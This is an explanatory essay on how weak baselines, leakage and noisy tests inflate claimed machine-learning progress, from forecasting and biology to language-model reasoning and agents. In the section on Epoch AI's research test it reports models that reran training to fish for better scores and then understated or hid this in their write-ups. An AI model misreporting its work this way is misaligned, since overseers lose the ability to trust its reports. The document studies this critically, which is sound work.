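In August 2026, Hyndman argued that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can replace many that staff would otherwise have to build and maintain. But he sees no demonstrated gain in accuracy in general, and announcements often conflate the two claims. The main support for his view on accuracy is a 2024 review by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on pretrained models often implemented the statistical methods badly, chose them selectively or left them out.

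Newer evidence addresses part of this criticism. Chronos-2 was compared with a combination of statistical methods, the kind of baseline Hyndman asks for, and its win rate was 41.6 percentage points higher than the combination's. Bergmeir's review predates Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Timestral. Hyndman's practical objections are harder to dismiss. An average over many fields is weak evidence of how a model will perform on one company's series, and well-implemented statistical models need little computing power, run quickly and are easy to explain.

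The developers also point to speed. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor, and that it is 50 times faster from start to finish than the most accurate fitted model for point forecasts. Mistral's smallest model needs 10 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor to forecast a day from three weeks of 15-minute data. Much of this advantage comes from skipping the fitting step, so it matters most to someone with many new series and less to a company that can fit a linear model once and use it for months.

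The Forecasting Company describes how Macrocosm, a firm that builds models of the American grid, used t0-beta to forecast Texas electricity prices a day ahead. The mean absolute error was $14.46 per megawatt-hour, compared with $23.57 for repeating the latest full day of prices. But t0-beta also received 21 other inputs, including weather and power plant outages, that the simpler forecast did not use. A linear regression with the same inputs would have shown how much of the 39% improvement came from the model.

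In a simulation of trading on these forecasts, t0-beta's strategy earned $14.94 million. A fixed bet that ignored forecasts earned $11.82 million, or 79% as much. Macrocosm also picked each model's strategy after seeing the whole period. Its test gives a strong reason to try t0-beta on electricity prices, but a weak estimate of how much the forecasts are worth.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

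The training data, model size, input length, tasks and baselines all changed at once. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt to separate their effects in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*. They trained on public and artificial data, using a plain transformer with patches and no new components. On GIFT-Eval, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1, another leading model. Granite-PatchTST-FM, which held second place in September, is a version of this transformer.

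This makes it hard to credit the leaders' accuracy to their special designs. In a magazine article, *Beyond the leaderboard* (2026), the same team argues that many improvements credited to architecture probably come from data and training. Several team members work at IBM, whose researchers developed the original PatchTST, so they have some interest in showing that the plain design is enough. But other results also suggest that the details of attention matter little. TiRex, a recurrent network that processes a series step by step, had the lowest average error on TS-Arena.

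Training data had a large effect. With the same number of training steps, a model trained only on artificial series did worst, one trained only on real data did better, and one trained on a mixture did best. Richer data also helped more than a larger model. Lengthening the input from 2,048 to 8,192 steps cut the relative MASE from 0.721 to 0.696, and linear models had similarly gained from longer windows in 2022. Most of these experiments started from a version whose training data overlapped with 23 of the 97 test cases, so contamination may explain part of the benefit of richer data.

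Model size seems to matter less. Mistral's largest model has a 7% lower error on GIFT-Eval than its smallest, with about 42 times as many parameters. Toto's largest version has nearly 12 times as many parameters as Timestral's but a higher error. On TS-Arena, the four sizes of Chronos-Bolt had almost the same average error, from 0.722 to 0.726, and it did not fall as size increased.

The effect of the new tasks is harder to separate from the effect of the new models. In the 2022 benchmarks, each dataset was one long record, and a linear model could learn its weights from thousands of windows. More than two thirds of GIFT-Eval's series are yearly, quarterly or monthly. Amazon also tests its models on another collection of 27 tasks, most of which have fewer than 300 past values per series on average. A linear model with a 336-step window can't run on series that short, while a pretrained model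 can use what it has learned from other series. This advantage of pretraining couldn't have appeared in the 2022 benchmarks, which had no short series.

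## Weak baselines and leakage in other sciences

Weak baselines and leakage also occur outside time series forecasting. Reviewers in several fields have re-run published comparisons between machine learning and older methods, and many of the reported wins disappeared. This pattern is common but not universal, since neural networks beat a very strong baseline in weather forecasting.

### Recommender systems

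Three years before the linear forecasters appeared, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found something similar in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, they collected 18 neural methods from four leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. They tested these seven against simple methods, such as suggesting items similar to those a user had already chosen. They gave each simple method 35 tuning trials and ran each network with the settings its own paper reported as best.

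Six of the seven networks did not consistently beat the simple methods. On data from the review site Epinions, ranking items by popularity put the item a user had chosen in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a network called CMN. The CMN paper did not include popularity as a baseline. The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but performed about as well as SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on the measure the team had tuned SLIM for.

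Some of the faults were in the tests. The code for two of the seven networks used the test score to choose how long to train, which is leakage. A third network, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on the training and test sets its developers shared. On new random splits, made as its paper described, it did about as well as ranking items by popularity.

A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural networks. The problem is older than deep learning. A 2009 analysis of search methods had already concluded that the reported improvements "don't add up".

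### Solvers for fluid equations

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations. A standard solver divides space into a grid and moves forward in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many teams have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. They searched the publications of every researcher they knew in the field, then every article that cited either of two key papers. They found 358 candidates, of which 82 met their criteria. Of these, 76 reported that the network outperformed the solver.

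They called a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first is to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed. The second is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation in question. To see why the first rule matters, suppose a flow is two-dimensional and the time step shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. A solver on a grid four times coarser in each direction then needs about 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times less work. If a network is only as accurate as that coarse solver, comparing it with the fine one overstates its speedup by a factor of about 64.

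By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) had a weak baseline. In 25 of them the solver was inefficient, and the other 35 failed only the rule on equal accuracy. Two more were doubtful, and 14 passed. The verdicts depend on two specialists' judgement, but the specialists passed an article whenever they were unsure, so the share is more likely too low than too high. The articles that passed tended to report smaller improvements.

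McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In the most cited article, the network's speedup fell from up to 1,000 times to about 7 times. That is still useful, so a weak baseline can exaggerate a real advantage as well as create a false one.

They also argue that researchers hide unfavourable results. Of the 76 articles in which the network outperformed standard solvers, 80% mention its relative speed or cost in the abstract. Only 8% do so among 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers. This difference is partly due to selection, because the 76 came from a review that only included articles comparing speeds. Seven of the 60 also compared speeds, and five of those mention it in the abstract, which is close to the rate in the first group. The other 53 are better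 evidence, because they never mention speed relative to standard solvers, although speed is the main reason to replace one.

### Predicting the effects of altered genes

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several teams have therefore built large neural networks, pretrained on data from millions of cells, to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

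Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these pretrained models and two other deep networks. In one task, the models learned from 100 single-gene experiments and 62 pairs, then predicted 62 new pairs. The baseline just adds the two single effects:

prediction(A and B) = measured(A) + measured(B) − control

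If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after altering A and 8 after altering B, adding the changes of 1 and 3 to 5 gives a prediction of 9 after altering both. All seven networks had clearly larger errors than this sum, which uses no data on pairs.

Adding the two single effects is hard to beat here because genes mostly act additively. Only 5,035 of 124,000 measured values, or 4%, differed detectably from the sum. A network would be most useful for finding those exceptions, but none found them better than a forecast of no change, which flags an exception wherever the two single effects have a large sum.

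The other task was to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training experiments. No network consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction of the average response to the other alterations. The best method was a linear model trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell, so data on altered cells helped more than pretraining on unaltered ones.

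Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the networks mostly with default settings and limited training to three days, so more tuning might have helped. They asked the networks' developers to check the code. The developers of one network sent a correction, but it made the results worse, and the team kept the original code. Earlier papers had used easier baselines. In the paper on scGPT, one of the pretrained models, the linear model's setup seems to have made it predict no change for any new gene.

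### The argument over metrics and data

Defenders of the networks replied that the usual measures can give high scores to predictions that miss the effect of the particular gene altered. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined one such measure, the correlation between predicted and true changes from untreated cells. Altered cells often differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with which gene was altered. Suppose four genes change by 3, −3, 1 and −1 on average over all experiments, and by 3, −3, 2 and −1 in one of them. Predicting the average for that experiment gives a correlation of 0.98 but misses the larger change in the third gene, which is the only difference specific to the experiment.

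Their alternative is a weighted squared error, with large weights for genes that respond unusually to a particular alteration and weights near zero for the rest. The average response then scores badly, as it should if the user wants to know what is special about one gene. But the weights come from the measured outcome, so a network that wrongly predicts changes in unaffected genes is barely penalized. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, agree that shared effects inflate the average response's score, and raise a similar objection to scoring only the genes that changed most.

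Miller and colleagues compared 13 measures on 14 datasets in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. On the measures that best separated good predictions from uninformative ones, deep networks beat the average, the forecast of no change and linear models. They beat the additive baseline only "in some cases". The reply is therefore more convincing for new single genes than for pairs, where Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had already tried other measures and gene subsets and got the same result.

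The datasets may favour simple methods too. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used majority vote to predict outcomes such as whether a gene's activity would rise or fall. This was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) cites a finding that responses in common benchmarks vary little from one alteration to another. This makes the average response hard to beat as a prediction, just as strong daily cycles make a linear forecaster hard to beat. The paper also warns that recording more cells does not necessarily add independent experiments.

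It is still unclear whether newer networks beat simple baselines. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a network that leads in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 once simple baselines are included. For one unfamiliar cell type, all five networks had mean absolute errors of 0.14 to 0.20, while using the average of untreated cells as the prediction gave an error of 0.014. Yet the new network was the best of all methods at distinguishing the effects of different alterations. It seems to have learned something about specific genes while getting the overall level of activity badly wrong, so whether it beats the baselines depends on what a biologist needs it for.

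### Leakage and the prediction of civil wars

Leakage can produce a false win even over a good baseline. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 reviews that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Some teams had no separate test set. Others had the same patients in both the training and test data, or used inputs that revealed the answer, such as a patient's blood pressure medication when predicting high blood pressure.

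These totals can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But their list would leave out any review that found no leakage, and among the reviews it includes, the share of papers with leakage ranges from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite images.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars to see how leakage affects conclusions. Several papers had reported that complex methods, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees), did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old linear method for estimating probabilities. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, had a separate test set and came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that reported an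 advantage for complex methods.

In one of the four studies, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in numbers carried information between the two. Two other teams wrongly reused a filled-in dataset. The fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome itself. After correction, the complex methods did no better than logistic regression in three cases. In the remaining case, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

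If four errors fell at random among 12 papers, they would land on the four that made the strong claims only once in 495 times. Kapoor and Narayanan presumably knew which papers those were and may have searched them harder, but the match is also likely because of how leakage works. It helped both simple and complex models, but it helped the complex ones more, so a leak tends to create the kind of advantage that makes a paper interesting. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

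The study also found that nine of the 12 papers did not test whether differences between models could be due to chance. One model's reported score of 0.85 came from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could have been anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

### Weather forecasting

McGreivy and Hakim's review leaves out weather forecasting, the clearest case of neural networks beating a strong baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has worked since the 1970s on a physics model that many meteorologists regard as the best in the world. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested a neural network, GraphCast, against the Centre's main high-resolution forecast, using weather from after GraphCast's training period. GraphCast had the lower error on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

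The Centre had produced the baseline forecasts itself, for its own users, so GraphCast's developers could not have weakened them by bad tuning. The error measure did help GraphCast, however. Blurring a storm whose position is uncertain lowers the expected squared error, and GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, whereas the physics model produces one sharp, realistic scenario.

A later comparison dealt with much of this objection. In 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, which produces many possible scenarios, and tested it against the Centre's set of scenarios with a measure that scores the whole range of outcomes. GenCast did better on about 97% of 1,320 combinations. In 2025 the Centre began to run its own neural network alongside the physics model. It had every reason to defend its old method, so it is unlikely to have done this if the gains existed only on benchmarks.

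The networks still depend on physics. They learned from decades of reconstructed weather, which the Centre made by combining observations with its physics model, and they start each forecast from a similar reconstruction of current weather. So the comparison shows only that a network can take over the forecasting step, not the whole system.

### Forecasting the activity of neurons

A bad linear baseline can also mislead when the deep networks are better. Minnick, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeProphecy*, predicted how often each of 27,212 mouse neurons would fire in the next 50 milliseconds, given the previous half second. They compared seven deep networks with several simple methods, including a linear model that used the recent activity of every neuron in the same session. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and the mean absolute error.

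| Model | Correlation | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, the best deep network | 0.500 | 0.283 |
| Transformer | 0.492 | 0.286 |
| Spiking network, the worst deep network | 0.430 | 0.301 |
| Linear, all neurons, tuned penalty | 0.023 | 0.813 |
| Linear, all neurons, fixed penalty | −0.015 | not listed |
| Linear, each neuron's own past | 0.001 | 0.253 |
| Last value repeated | −0.003 | 0.260 |

With a fixed, very small penalty on large weights, the linear model reached a correlation of 1.000 on the training data and −0.015 on later data. It had about 7,000 inputs per neuron and had fitted the noise. Minnick and colleagues say their leakage checks caught this, but leakage would have raised the later score too. The model overfitted, so the result is worthless as evidence about linear models.

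They then chose the linear model's penalty separately for each recording session, from four values. The model's correlation rose to 0.023, but the worst deep network's was still almost 19 times higher. This comparison favours the linear model, because they chose its penalty on the same data they used to score it.

Tuning therefore doesn't explain the deep networks' lead over this linear model, though a better linear baseline may exist. For example, first compressing the activity of hundreds of neurons into a few shared patterns would leave far fewer weights to fit. Repeating the last value also showed no correlation with the next one, which is odd because firing rates usually drift over a two-hour recording, so that result is worth checking.

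Two of the simplest methods beat every deep network on mean absolute error. Most 50-millisecond intervals contain no firing, so a model can get a low absolute error by nearly always predicting a value close to zero. Correlation is more informative here, and someone who looked only at absolute error would wrongly conclude that the deep networks had failed.

### Why weak baselines persist

In most of these fields the people who propose a method also run its competitors. They may spend months on their own model and an afternoon on the baseline. Picking the best of 40 settings also produces an apparent lead, even when all 40 are equally good. The CMN paper does not report how its baselines were tuned. Tuning a rival method can also take expertise that the team lacks. McGreivy and Hakim note that even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation.

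Many teams compare a new network only with other networks. Several recommender papers used neural collaborative filtering as a leading baseline. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-ran it, two simple methods beat it on one dataset, and SLIM, a linear method from 2011, beat it on the other. A newer network could therefore improve on neural collaborative filtering and still be worse than SLIM. FEDformer's comparison with Autoformer had the same weakness.

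Such errors last because later teams can copy a baseline's poor published score without running the baseline themselves, as happened with DLinear's results from short windows. A team that only copies the score has no chance to notice that it is poor.

Researchers have little to gain from fixing these problems. Reviewers reward new ideas and positive results, and a stronger baseline can only shrink the reported improvement. McGreivy and Hakim think most of the researchers mean well but are more interested in where machine learning helps than in where it doesn't. Careers and funding also depend on the belief that it will help. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results.

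Critics may also be tempted to leave a famous network badly tuned, because a paper in which a simple method defeats it attracts attention. Asking the network's developers to check the code, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did, is a partial safeguard. Weather forecasting had a better safeguard, because a separate organisation with a strong interest in accuracy had produced the baseline.

### How often a fair comparison would reverse the result

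Reviewers can identify weak baselines by reading articles, but they have to rerun a comparison to find out whether its result holds. McGreivy and Hakim did this for ten articles, and seven of the results were reversed. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all 60 articles with weak baselines, because the ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. If the 14 comparisons that passed are sound, the reruns imply only that between 7 and 59 of the 76 reported wins (9% to 78%) would be reversed.

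The range for recommender systems is also wide, because 11 of the 18 networks remain untested. Simple methods often beat six of the seven that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce. Papers with working code may be more careful than the rest, in which case the untested ones would do worse, or their flaws may just be easier to find. In the civil war study, all four claims of a large advantage failed, but four is a small sample, and the study covered only papers with complete code and data.

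A real estimate would require drawing published claims at random and retesting each one against a baseline that an independent specialist had chosen and tuned, which none of these reviews did.

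## Judging claims that AI systems have become more capable

Weak baselines, lucky runs and leaked test data also distort claims about language models. A model's score depends heavily on how testers run it, including how they word the prompt, how long an answer they allow and which tools they provide. If they run a model badly, they underestimate it, and anything they compare it with looks like a bigger advance than it is.

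### Understated starting scores

In early 2025, many teams were training small language models with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards*, a widely shared paper, reported that this training could work well even when the rewards weren't based on correct answers. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points.

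Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked this paper and six others. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with the developer's figure or the result of a standardised test, and found that most of the papers had reported a score that was far too low. *Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% before training, but the standardised score is 64.3%, and two other teams had measured 63.6% and 64.8%.

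| What training rewarded | Claimed gain (points) | Gain over a start of 64.3% (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 11 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 9 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | 9 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1 |

The last column doesn't give the true gains because it mixes two test set-ups, and a better set-up might have raised the scores after training too. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the teams had not released the trained models. But rewarding the format alone added 16.4 points, about the same as the gap between the two starting scores. Much of the claimed gain may therefore have come from the model learning the answer format the test required, which a better prompt can achieve without training.

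Random rewards may also have had an effect of their own. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, the usual training algorithm, on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model was already more likely to choose, while an older algorithm did not. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, this drift raises its score without teaching it anything. That would fit the original paper's finding that random rewards often failed with other model families. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly trace such surprising results to how well the model already suits the task.

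*Spurious Rewards* probably found a real effect in Qwen models, but its size is uncertain. Some later papers are more careful. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discloses that its starting model, Qwen3, scored lower than the developer reported, gives the result of every run, and warns that a small difference between two settings does not prove them equal.

### Noise in a thirty-question exam

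The standardised scores come from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One popular test at the time, the 2024 AIME, is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small tests like this varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different hardware shifted them by up to 8.

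For one common starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard deviation over ten runs was 4.8 points. Suppose a team trains five variants that are all exactly as good as this model, tests each once and reports the best score. The team can expect an apparent gain of 1.16 × 4.8 = 5.6 points, by the best-of-n formula. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 8 points but not one of 2.

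Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that other teams had made by training this one further with reinforcement learning. They averaged ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
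| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. On AIME 2024, the re-test found gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points, none statistically significant. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues say FastCuRL's gain did not carry over to the newer exam. That seems a little harsh, since 4.7 of the 7.6 points remained.

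Other gains disappeared on the newer exam. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a method called LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 exam but lost 0.9 on the 2025 one, while Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 one. This looks like overfitting to the older exam, though the starting model solved fewer than three of the 2025 problems, so those problems may just have been too hard. On MATH-500, both methods clearly improved on the starting model but scored below the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions.

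Training on worked solutions held up better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5 on AIME 2024 and 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the model it started from. But its training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and models that learn from their own attempts don't have that help. Reinforcement learning also worked for Open Reasoner Zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, though in their table it scored lower on one of the six.

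The re-tests show that particular training recipes added little to small models from early 2025. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning adds little in general.

### The sixfold gain of November 2026

When a team releases its work, others can quickly supply a missing baseline, as happened in a more recent case. On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming* that the small model tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text). The edit removed a pattern that caused the loops, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

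The researchers acknowledged that stopping loops does not make a model better at maths. The same approach did almost nothing for another small model that rarely loops. But Maier pointed out that they did not compare the edit with simpler ways of stopping loops.

The easiest way was to leave the model's "thinking" mode off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model then scored 44.0% to 51.7%, depending on how one counts answers. In another replication with thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the unedited one. The researchers replied, correctly, that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights", but a user who wants correct answers doesn't need to change the weights.

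The original abstract, quoted in Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), stresses that the scores before and after the edit used the same sampling settings. The comparison was still unfair, because those settings suited the unedited model badly. Comparing DLinear with transformers on the same 96-step window was also unfair, because the window suited DLinear badly.

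*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added another baseline, an edit made by ordinary training restricted to a small number of weights, which took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored higher, with 52.1% against about 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained edit gave 62.2%.

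Astra's edit was therefore still a useful repair, and it beat training even with the longer limit, but the claim of a sixfold gain in mathematical ability did not hold up. Others could establish this within about three weeks because the MIT team had released the edited model and complete logs.

### Cheap baselines for agents

Agents are language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The obvious cheap baseline for an elaborate agent is to let a simple one try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

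1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 probability of being correct, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 97%. Making several attempts only helps if there is a way to recognise a correct one, but programming problems often come with example tests that do this.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested three simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. "Retry" runs the model again when its program fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature on each new attempt. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only after a failure.

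| Method | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Warming did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, which planned, criticised and revised their own code. One of those agents, LATS, cost far more to run than warming. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against cost. Choosing randomly between two agents also provides a baseline on such a plot. Sending each problem to escalation or warming with equal probability would solve 89.1% of problems on average for $1.36, so a new agent at that price has to solve more than 89.1% to improve on this baseline.

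*LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a small model works on desktop computer tasks and hands some of them to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. One of the small models, EvoCUA-8B, completes 42.4% of the tasks alone. The paper compares the system with a baseline that hands over the same share of tasks at random, averaged over 10,000 random draws. Both use the stronger model equally often, so any lead over the baseline must come from better choices about which tasks to hand over.

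### Epoch AI's test on an unseen method

Developers also want to know whether agents can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The baseline was SDPO, a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been exposed to the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time but no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

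Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at equal training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, down from 35% before these adjustments. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups overstated the gains and novelty of their work. The models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, a best-of-n effect that also inflates the results of human teams. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

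The comparison was demanding because SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts at a new method probably fall well short of that. Models that don't match SDPO could still be doing as well as a typical researcher on a typical attempt, so the test is better evidence about full automation than about how useful the models are in a laboratory.

The test also became outdated quickly. Before Epoch AI had finished the write-up, companies released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it was given for the method's name. Its score is therefore little evidence that it can invent a method. The results are still some evidence of how well models carry out a known method, because neither of the newer models matched the original result despite knowing SDPO.

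Testing agents on unpublished work avoids this problem for a while. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results. They knew the subject best but may have favoured their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample.

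Prime Intellect, an AI company, used a different safeguard in 2026 when it had AI agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, so they could not gain much by fixing careless settings. Their target was 2,600 steps, the best result humans had claimed. That claim is public, so future models may have been trained on text explaining how to reach it.

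AI may speed up research even if it fails to invent a method alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a November study of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Both findings can be true if people still supply many of the best ideas and AI speeds up the rest of the work.

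### Errors that understate a capability

The errors in these cases do not all point the same way.

| Error | Measured capability | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts or settings for the old model only | old model too low | too large |
| Test answers in the new model's training data | new model too high | too large |
| Reporting only the new model's best run | new model too high | too large |
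| Poor prompts, tools or settings for the new model | new model too low | too small |

Poor prompting can make a model look weaker than it is before training, which makes the training method look more effective. *Spurious Rewards* understated what Qwen could already do, and so overstated what training had added.

Tooling matters as much as prompts for agents. When Epoch AI re-ran the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with better tools, the same models' scores changed considerably, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Obstacles unrelated to ability can also count against an agent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store. People had to step in five times, which an automatic test might have recorded as a failure, but four of those interventions were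 due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash.

A single test can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. In its 2024 report on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR noted that the tasks were smaller than real research projects and had clearer goals, which makes agents look more capable. But agents cost far less than human experts, so a developer could afford to give them many more attempts.

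An understated score does the most harm when a developer uses it to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes added safeguards for both. It also concludes that none of the models reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An error in this last judgement would be more serious, because needed safeguards may be missing, whereas an error in either of the first two would mean that OpenAI built safeguards it did not need.

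Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 3% of attempts. A test with 30 attempts would produce no successes 40% of the time (0.97³⁰ = 0.40). But a user who makes 100 attempts and can recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore also include the retry baseline, to show what a persistent user could achieve.

Evaluators need the developer's help to get a model's best performance. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a set-up guide for OpenAI's agent software, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. Even so, METR's estimate of how long a software task Sol could handle depended heavily on how it treated the model's runs. OpenAI also had to approve the report, which limits the report's independence.

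Negative results can go out of date within months. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test in which a model plays a complex board game repeatedly. Ou later found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. The July result was probably correct for the models available then. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that if AI speeds up its own development, progress could outpace the ability to measure it. A report that AI lacks a capability therefore needs to give the date and list the models tested.

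### Where the comparison with forecasting fails

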